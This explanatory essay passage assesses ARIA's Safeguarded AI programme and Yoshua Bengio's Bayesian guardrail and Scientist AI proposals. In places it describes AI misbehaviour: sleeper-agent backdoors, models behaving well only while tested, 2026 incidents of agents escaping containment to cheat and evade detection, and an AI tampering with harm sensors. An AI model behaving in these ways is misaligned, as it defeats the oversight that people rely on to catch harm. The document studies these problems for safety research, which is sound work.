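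If the programme takes public money from empirical work, there should be some record of ministers or ARIA weighing one against the other. If it takes researchers, their earlier careers and other job offers should show that they would otherwise have done empirical work. If talk of guarantees makes testing look inadequate, some official should have cut or delayed a testing scheme for that reason. Hatfield-Dodds comes closest to claiming that the programme diverts money and people when he says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verified software is no substitute for work on AI safety, but he offers no such evidence.

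### Where would the £59m have gone?

Over the programme's three and a half years, £59m averages about £17m a year. ARIA hasn't spread the money evenly, since its £20m cybersecurity call funds work that starts in September 2026 at the earliest.

In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100m for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund that began with £15m and supports theory as well as experiments. These are opening figures, not current budgets, and they cover different periods. Still, ARIA set aside almost four times as much for one unproven approach as the Alignment Project had at launch for the whole field.

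The comparison shows that the programme is large, but not that it took money from anyone else. ARIA has its own budget, initially £800m for programmes across all of science, and decides what to fund. If it had turned Dalrymple down, the £59m would most likely have gone to another ARIA programme, perhaps on robotics or the climate. ARIA was also one of the Alignment Project's backers.

Without Safeguarded AI, ARIA probably wouldn't have funded a standard testing programme instead, because it looks for work that nobody else is likely to do. In the original thesis, Dalrymple argued that very little research went into quantitative guarantees, even by the standards of AI safety, because most people thought them impossible or too slow to be useful. AI companies and a state institute already supported tests of frontier models. Some kinds of empirical work do have few funders, and ARIA could have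 appointed a director to pursue one of them. It's fair to regret that it didn't, but that doesn't show that Safeguarded AI took money from empirical work.

The cancelled machine-learning organisation could have taken more money from empirical safety work, because it would also have needed other funders. Charities that support AI safety were obvious ones to ask, and their money might otherwise have paid for someone else's experiments.

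### Who are the researchers?

ARIA's list of its 22 theory projects gives a title, a leader and usually an institution for each. Sorted by title, they fall into these fields:

| Field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Category theory | 9 |
| Formal verification and certificates | 6 |
| Logic, programming languages and modelling languages | 5 |
| Complex systems | 1 |
| AI safety theory | 1 |

The sorting is rough because several projects could go in two rows. None has control engineering as its main subject, although the work on certificates borrows from it. Most of the project leaders work at universities, and one works at a company, Hashberg. The leader of "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" seems very unlikely to have been testing chatbots for dangerous answers otherwise.

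Vanessa Kosoy leads the project on AI safety theory, a subject she worked on before the programme existed. Dalrymple's original thesis cites a way of combining probability with nondeterminism that she and Alexander Appel published in 2021, and he describes its motivation as entirely AI safety. But her work is mathematical, so the grant probably kept her working on theory. Three other project titles mention neural networks, machine learning or AI agents. At least one project leader, and probably more, had already worked on the safety of machine learning, but ARIA's list doesn't describe their earlier careers.

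The other strands draw partly on industry. For instance, the start-up HASH leads the research on how people and AI agents should work together on models and proofs, as well as its work on medicine supplies.

The machine-learning organisation was again the bigger threat. Dalrymple wanted it to recruit world-class machine-learning researchers and engineers, and listed as an open question whether the programme could find strong enough people in Britain or bring them there. AI companies and the AI Security Institute want to hire the same people. But ARIA stopped the selection process before choosing a winner. In the preparatory phase, ARIA (2025) offered grants to at most five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, for three and a half months, which adds up to at most about three person-years of work.

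A few of the programme's staff did come from AI safety. According to ARIA, Ammann has worked for nearly a decade to make transformative AI go well, and she founded an organisation that studies the foundations of intelligent behaviour. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who leads on science and technology, comes from formal verification and machine learning. He also helps run a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, so he may add more people to the field than he takes from it.

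Career advice may have had a wider effect. In June 2020 the careers charity 80,000 Hours suggested formal verification as a promising path, partly because it might help with AI alignment. This could have drawn some safety-minded students towards proofs and away from experiments. But the advice came four years before Safeguarded AI began, and the students who followed it might not have become experimenters anyway.

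### Does talk of guarantees make testing look worse?

In the original thesis, Dalrymple granted that empirical methods bring incremental benefits but wrote that they "empirically cannot be relied upon to ensure safety, even in combination". One of his reasons was that users build programs that repeatedly call a model and feed its answers back to it, which creates far more situations than any test can cover. He also cited *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a hidden cue and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

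That experiment is empirical safety work. Dalrymple needed it to show what the usual methods can't do, so his argument is a reason to keep funding such research. He also called the AI Security Institute's work deeply complementary to ARIA's. He expected the institute to inform policy directly, while ARIA's research might open new options in three to ten years.

A busy official could still conclude that tests are a stopgap until proofs are available. Ammann wants the programme's example to influence AI safety and governance, and if she succeeds by making claims that are too strong, she could harm testing.

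Hatfield-Dodds's more specific complaint is that advocates present proof as a complement to current practice while also calling that practice irresponsible and inadequate. He admits that these statements often come from different people. Omohundro, for example, holds that any approach to safety that works against powerful AI must use formal methods, which goes well beyond asking for a share of the research budget. Conversely, he thinks a 1979 paper by three prominent sceptics of program proofs set computer science back by decades. But he has no more evidence than ARIA's critics do of what would have happened otherwise.

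Little evidence so far supports the claim that the programme draws attention away from empirical safety work. In autumn 2026, officials and executives still relied on evaluators and auditors in their plans for AI. They may not have been listening to the advocates of proof, in which case a successful demonstration by ARIA could still change their minds.

### The portfolio argument

In her 2025 essay, Ammann argued for a portfolio of research that would offer the best available protection at each stage of AI development. She doesn't ask anyone to stop testing. Proof-based methods would be one part of the portfolio, mainly for AI so capable that today's evaluations and training would probably no longer be enough.

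This argument is strongest if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose a company's tests miss one dangerous fault in ten. A second set of tests, written by similar people, might miss half of the faults that got past the first, leaving 5 per cent of all dangerous faults. If the company instead added a verified container that failed to stop three faults in ten, for unrelated reasons, only 3 per cent would remain, even though the container is much less reliable than the tests.

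Proofs and tests often fail for unrelated reasons, because a proof covers inputs that no tester tried, and a test can reveal a faulty assumption in a proof. But a hazard that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the tests and the specification. Money spent on threat modelling would help with both, which is the best argument for Hatfield-Dodds's preference. A team that spends nine-tenths of its time formalising dangers it already understands has little time left to find new ones.

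He accepts the portfolio, calls formal verification an important part of it, and likes the idea of using formal tools to extend current practice. Hypothesis, the testing program he maintained, is an example. A programmer states a property, for instance that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and Hypothesis looks for an input that breaks it. It can also pass some of these properties to an automatic solver, which tries to prove them. Writing down what should always be true is useful for both testing and proof, so a researcher who learns to do it for ARIA can still contribute to testing.

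The two sides still disagree about how much of the portfolio should go to proofs and how advocates should describe them. One researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI described it as a few imperfect layers of protection among others, and said that if people agree with this, "guaranteed" is a misnomer. The case for a diverse portfolio doesn't by itself justify spending £59m on proofs, because it would support £5m just as well. Neither side has estimated how much risk an extra million pounds would remove in each kind of research.

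### Does software security count as AI safety?

Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security, but he wrote that it isn't really an AI safety agenda by itself, only a possible part of one. This distinction matters more now that ARIA has turned to cybersecurity. If ministers count all £59m as spending on AI safety, they may believe the field is better funded than it is.

The reply is that someone could steal a company's model weights, remove the safety training and run the model without any monitoring. ARIA's cybersecurity call therefore invites projects on the software that runs AI models, including ways to keep the weights secret and unaltered and to separate customers who share the same computers. It also invites work on the proof checkers.

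However, verified software would stop only some thieves. By the call's estimate, attacks that don't rely on phishing, other trickery or a compromised supplier account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. That estimate mostly reflects ordinary crime, and a state that wants a model's weights can bribe an employee if it can't hack the software. Closing one route is still useful because it lets defenders concentrate on the others.

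Secure software can also help empirical researchers directly. To find out whether a model will attack other computers, they have to let it try in a test environment, and the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that those companies' environments weren't secure enough. A verified container would make such experiments safer and would also help with *AI control*, the study of how to get useful work from an AI that may be hostile. But the call leaves out misconfiguration, and a correct container can still leak if it is set up badly.

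Other targets have a weaker connection to AI. One of ARIA's examples is a verified version of SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers. Hospitals and banks would benefit from it even if AI were harmless. It would reduce the damage a rogue AI could do, but so would many other improvements to infrastructure. Projects to contain AI agents or protect model weights are AI safety work in a fairly strict sense. Ammann's own word, *resilience*, describes the rest more accurately.

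### Would industry have paid for it?

The move to cybersecurity brings ARIA closer to work that companies already fund. The call mentions growing investment in the relevant AI abilities. It also cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. AI companies may also want such tasks for training, as Dalrymple told ARIA.

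Companies have done much more to find flaws than to prove that a whole class of them is absent. ARIA also requires its teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which a firm might prefer to keep private. ARIA values a robust defence at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide, but customers may not pay for it because, as with the water company, much of the benefit goes to others. This is a standard reason for public funding, and it is stronger for widely shared components than for a product that a single company could sell.

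The overlap does strengthen the complaint that ARIA could have used its money better. ARIA once excluded verified software from the applications strand, and companies have more reason to pay for it now that AI has made proofs cheaper. But if ARIA pays for something a company would have bought, the company keeps its money, and nobody knows whether it would spend the savings on safety research, more chips or something else.

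The eight cybersecurity projects would employ only about 16 to 32 people, since ARIA expects each team to have two to four members. ARIA also expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle. Over six cycles that could reach £1.2m, more than two-fifths of an average award, and it would go to suppliers of computing and AI rather than to researchers. ARIA wants people who combine security engineering with formal methods, so their absence is more likely to affect the security teams that guard model weights than the teams that run evaluations.

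ARIA could collect better evidence at little cost. It could ask every applicant what they would do without a grant, then compare what the teams that narrowly won and narrowly lost went on to do. If the teams that lost found commercial funding for the same projects, ARIA's money made little difference. If several went to work on testing AI models instead, critics would have their first real evidence that the programme draws people away from empirical safety work.

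## How has Yoshua Bengio, as scientific director, defended the approach?

Yoshua Bengio is the best-known scientist to have joined Safeguarded AI, and he has argued since 2024 that powerful AI needs quantitative safety bounds. Most of his own research, however, aims to get those bounds by having a neural network estimate the risk of each action, whereas ARIA wants a proof about a model that people have audited. His work is therefore a better defence of guaranteed safe AI in general than of ARIA's version.

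ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* announced Bengio's appointment on 7 August 2024. He was to advise on the whole programme, focusing particularly on the applications and machine-learning strands. The programme's change of course left little of the original plans for either strand.

Bengio may no longer be the programme's scientific director. In November 2026 the team on Ammann's programme page included Dalrymple, as technical advisor, but not Bengio. ARIA doesn't seem to have announced a departure, so it is unclear whether or when he left. He is now co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025.

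### What he thinks tests can't show

ARIA explained Bengio's appointment by pointing to the similarity between his research and its gatekeeper. He gave his own reasons most clearly in two essays from that summer. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he appealed to the precautionary principle and feared that people might "sleepwalk – even race – into a fog" with a catastrophe behind it.

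The other essay, Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, appeared three weeks after he joined the programme. He endorses safety tests more warmly than Dalrymple did, and thinks the law should require them. But he agrees with Dalrymple that passing them doesn't show an AI to be safe. Attackers may try something the testers didn't, and the AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

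Bengio calls such tests spot checks, because they judge an AI in general from a few special cases. He would instead have a guardrail calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm each time the AI proposes an action, and block the action if the bound is too high. This avoids having to choose which cases to test, since the guardrail examines each case as it comes up. But someone still has to show that the guardrail's estimates are right, which will probably require tests.

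Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, discusses incidents from that year in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection. The incidents make his worry about tests more credible, though they aren't evidence that his alternative would have worked.

### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) set out the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the others may outvote the member who is right. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that. But then a single member with a far-fetched theory can veto everything, so the committee should ignore theories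 that the evidence has made implausible.

The plausibility of a theory τ after some data D is its *posterior* probability. By Bayes' rule,

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ),

where P(τ) is the *prior*, the theory's probability before the data, and P(D | τ) is the probability that the theory gave to the data.

Suppose an AI proposes to overload a power line tonight. Engineers have three theories about the line, and a warning light that is more likely to come on if the line is bad. The light has stayed off every day so far.

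| Theory | Prior | Chance of no warning on a given day | Chance of a blackout tonight | Posterior after 3 quiet days | Posterior after 10 quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60% | 100% | 0.1% | 78% | 95% |
| Worn | 30% | 80% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Damaged | 10% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

After three quiet days, the average risk estimate is 1.3 per cent. If the engineers accept anything below 5 per cent, the AI may go ahead. But if the line is damaged, the true risk is 50 per cent.

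Bengio and Cohen's first theorem uses a "cautious but plausible" theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated probability of harm. After three days, this is the theory that the line is damaged, so the guardrail blocks the action. After ten days, it is the theory that the line is worn, which gives a 2 per cent probability of harm, and the guardrail allows the action.

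The theorem assumes that the true theory belongs to a countable set of distinct theories and has a prior above zero, and that the observations are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. With enough data, the cautious theory's harm estimate is then never below the true theory's. This is because a theory with a lower harm estimate could be chosen as the cautious theory only if its posterior were higher than the true theory's, and eventually no theory has a higher posterior.

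Unfortunately the theorem doesn't reveal when "eventually" has arrived. Observations also aren't independent when an AI's own actions affect what it sees next. The second theorem drops both the independence and the waiting. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. If

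α < δ · P(true theory),

this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every moment and for every proposed action, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof uses the same idea as the gambler's argument for barrier certificates. The inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Unless that happens, the posterior stays at or above δ times the prior, which is more than α, so the true theory stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set then can't be lower than the true value.

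With α at 1 per cent, the guardrail in the example keeps the damaged-line theory for three quiet days and drops it after the fourth, when its posterior falls to 0.9 per cent. The guardrail then estimates the risk at 2 per cent, which is low enough to pass. A damaged line has a one-in-sixteen chance of giving no warning for the first four days, so it is quite possible for the guardrail to drop the theory when it is true. This is consistent with the theorem, which, with a prior of 10 per cent, limits the chance of ever dropping the true theory to one in ten.

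### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the theorems on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values determines how much each arm pays on average, so there are 1,024 possible theories. Individual payouts vary at random. If a payout is too large, the machine explodes and the game ends, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

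They compared guardrails based on each theorem with one that averaged over the theories and one that was given the true pattern, which a real guardrail would not have. When α was close to zero, the guardrail from the second theorem blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked hardly anything, and the machine exploded often. At values in between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail from the first theorem blocked about as many actions as the second did with a small α.

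This is a weak result for the method. Each pattern has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. At settings that cautious, the guardrail is safe mainly because it permits so little. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the medium settings that earned more reward. When α was large, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

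Even the cheating guardrail did badly when it permitted any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent. If every turn carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 93 per cent. An AI that takes thousands of actions therefore needs a very strict limit on the risk of each one.

### Four difficulties outside the casino

The simulation included the true theory among its 1,024 candidates by design, but real engineers can't be sure they have thought of it. If a saboteur has disconnected the warning light, none of the three theories about the power line is right. The posterior will settle on the healthy line, which fits the data best, however dangerous the line may be. One critic, in *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, calls the 2024 paper technically careful but asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions for such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee should establish.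 For this condition, at least, nobody can. The chance that the true theory is missing is part of δ in the earlier bound on total risk, the probability that the world model is unsound. (The δ in Bengio's theorem is a different quantity, the chance that misleading data will defeat the guardrail.)

Considering far more theories is the obvious remedy, but it makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose one theory agrees with the healthy-line theory about everything that has happened so far, but predicts that the first overload will certainly cause a blackout. It seems far-fetched, so its prior is a million times smaller than the healthy-line theory's. Past data can't reduce that ratio further, because the two theories made the same predictions about it. If α is well below one in a million, the guardrail will never allow the line to carry more than it has carried before.

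Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, which would give the guardrail evidence against some of the paranoid theories. This should help with routine work but much less with new inventions, since nobody can demonstrate those yet. A sound overapproximation has the same trade-off, but Bengio's version has the advantage that evidence can narrow the set of theories automatically.

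A computer can calculate the posterior exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for every plausible theory of a national grid, so Bengio would train a neural network to estimate it. He argues that the estimates improve with more computing power, so this kind of safety could increase as AI gets stronger. That would be unusual and valuable. But his argument is about what happens as computing power grows without limit, and engineers can't use it to work out how large the network's errors are today.

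An agent that searches for profitable actions will also tend to find those whose risk the network underestimates, just as a grid controller may exploit the optimistic parts of its model. Bengio raised this objection himself in the abstract of his seminar talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, where he asked whether training the network could itself create loopholes with "an optimistic bias regarding harm".

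The last difficulty is defining harm. The 2024 paper doesn't require a written safety rule, but somebody has to supply data about harm, and the paper leaves that to future work. Bengio hopes the network will learn to interpret rules in ordinary language and treat different readings as competing theories. If the rule is "cause no serious harm to customers", a cautious guardrail would probably reject a nightly blackout in Leeds even though nobody had listed it. This improves on a formula that covers only frequency, but nobody can prove that the network interprets the words as people meant them.

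An AI might also learn to interfere with the records. The theories "harm has occurred" and "a sensor has recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the sensor works. Once someone tampers with the sensor, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the tampering happens. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before the misleading data arrives.

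### From the guardrail to Scientist AI

Bengio's larger project is Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains without goals of its own. LawZero exists to build it. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in 2026, put the total raised at about $35 million.

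In his launch essay, *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio questioned whether it is still wise to model AI on people, given their biases and capacity for deception. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

The most detailed account is Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design has three stages:

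1. A program sorts the training data into facts and claims. Direct measurements and proven theorems count as facts. For almost everything else, it records only that a certain person said a certain thing.
2. A network, the *Predictor*, learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given those records. A second network proposes explanations, and must always consider the possibility that a claim is simply true.
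3. Ordinary, auditable code decides what to do with the answers. Before it releases one, it asks the Predictor how likely that is to cause harm.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a forecast that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The Predictor learns as a fact that someone made the forecast, but must infer from the evidence whether the forecast is true. A standard language model, by contrast, learns to continue the text as its author might have, and Bengio fears that it picks up human drives in doing so.

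The training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If an AI announces that a bank will fail, for example, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. An AI that was rewarded when its published forecasts came true could learn to cause bank runs. The Predictor gets no such reward because it trains on a fixed set of past records.

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would help to cause a specified harm despite the guardrail:

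P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

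Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many separate occasions. If a catastrophe required 40 independent errors, each with an even chance of happening, the probability of all 40 would be about one in a trillion. But a Predictor with a hidden goal would make its errors for a common reason, so they wouldn't be independent. The theorem deals with this by assuming that training doesn't make such Predictors much more common. The rule against rewarding consequences makes that assumption more plausible, because training then gives such Predictors no direct advantage, but doesn't prove it.

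The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the Predictor, and it defines safety relative to what the data could reveal, not to the truth. The paper states what the program that sorts facts from claims must do but gives no algorithm for it. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also conceded that the design doesn't fully solve the problem of getting an AI to reveal everything it knows.

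So far the results are mainly theoretical. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published the earlier work by Bengio and colleagues in 2025. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) says the safety case depends on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. Bengio is more confident than this evidence warrants. In January 2026, he said his research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*). But he doesn't think the problem is solved in practice. He wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

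### An ally of ARIA's method, or a rival?

Both methods fit the definition of guaranteed safe AI, since the world model in that definition can be a probability distribution over many theories. They differ in what people have to trust. In ARIA's design, people read the model and a small program checks the proof, whereas Bengio's keeps the theories and their probabilities in a neural network that nobody can read in full, though it can give an explanation with each answer. The forum post *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which presents the 2024 paper to AI safety researchers, describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety".

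The guardrail also has to be much more capable than a proof checker. Bengio said it must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero hopes a successful demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the best commercial models. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with those companies in a race that ARIA has declined to enter.

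Bengio's guardrail would be most useful for systems such as chatbots, where ARIA's method works worst. An AI that interprets language and estimates harm might at least reduce the risk there. Either method could be used for a power grid, but ARIA's is the better choice if engineers can write an adequate model of the grid, because other people can check the engineers' work.

The two approaches could also work together. A Bayesian system could consider other models and estimate the chance that the audited one is wrong, which a proof can't do. If it gave a 2 per cent posterior probability to theories in which the grid behaves in ways the audited model excludes, engineers would know that a certified risk of one in ten thousand was misleading. They could then identify those theories, and widen the model or take more measurements. The estimate would come from a fallible network, but using it to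 find faults in a model people can read is safer than relying on the network to approve actions.

Bengio's research could therefore plausibly complement ARIA's method, and it gives some independent support to ARIA's doubts about testing. It doesn't show that people can write faithful models of complicated systems, which was the hardest premise of the original bet. His decision to have a network learn its theories, instead of asking experts to write them all down, even suggests he expects hand-audited models to cover too little of the world.

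Bengio doesn't seem to have commented publicly on ARIA's change of course. The revised thesis relies on commercial AI agents to write software and proofs, and he considers agents trained in the usual way untrustworthy. He might accept the plan because a checker examines the agents' work, or he might object that it gives such agents more to do. Without a statement from him, his name shouldn't be used to support or oppose the revised plan.
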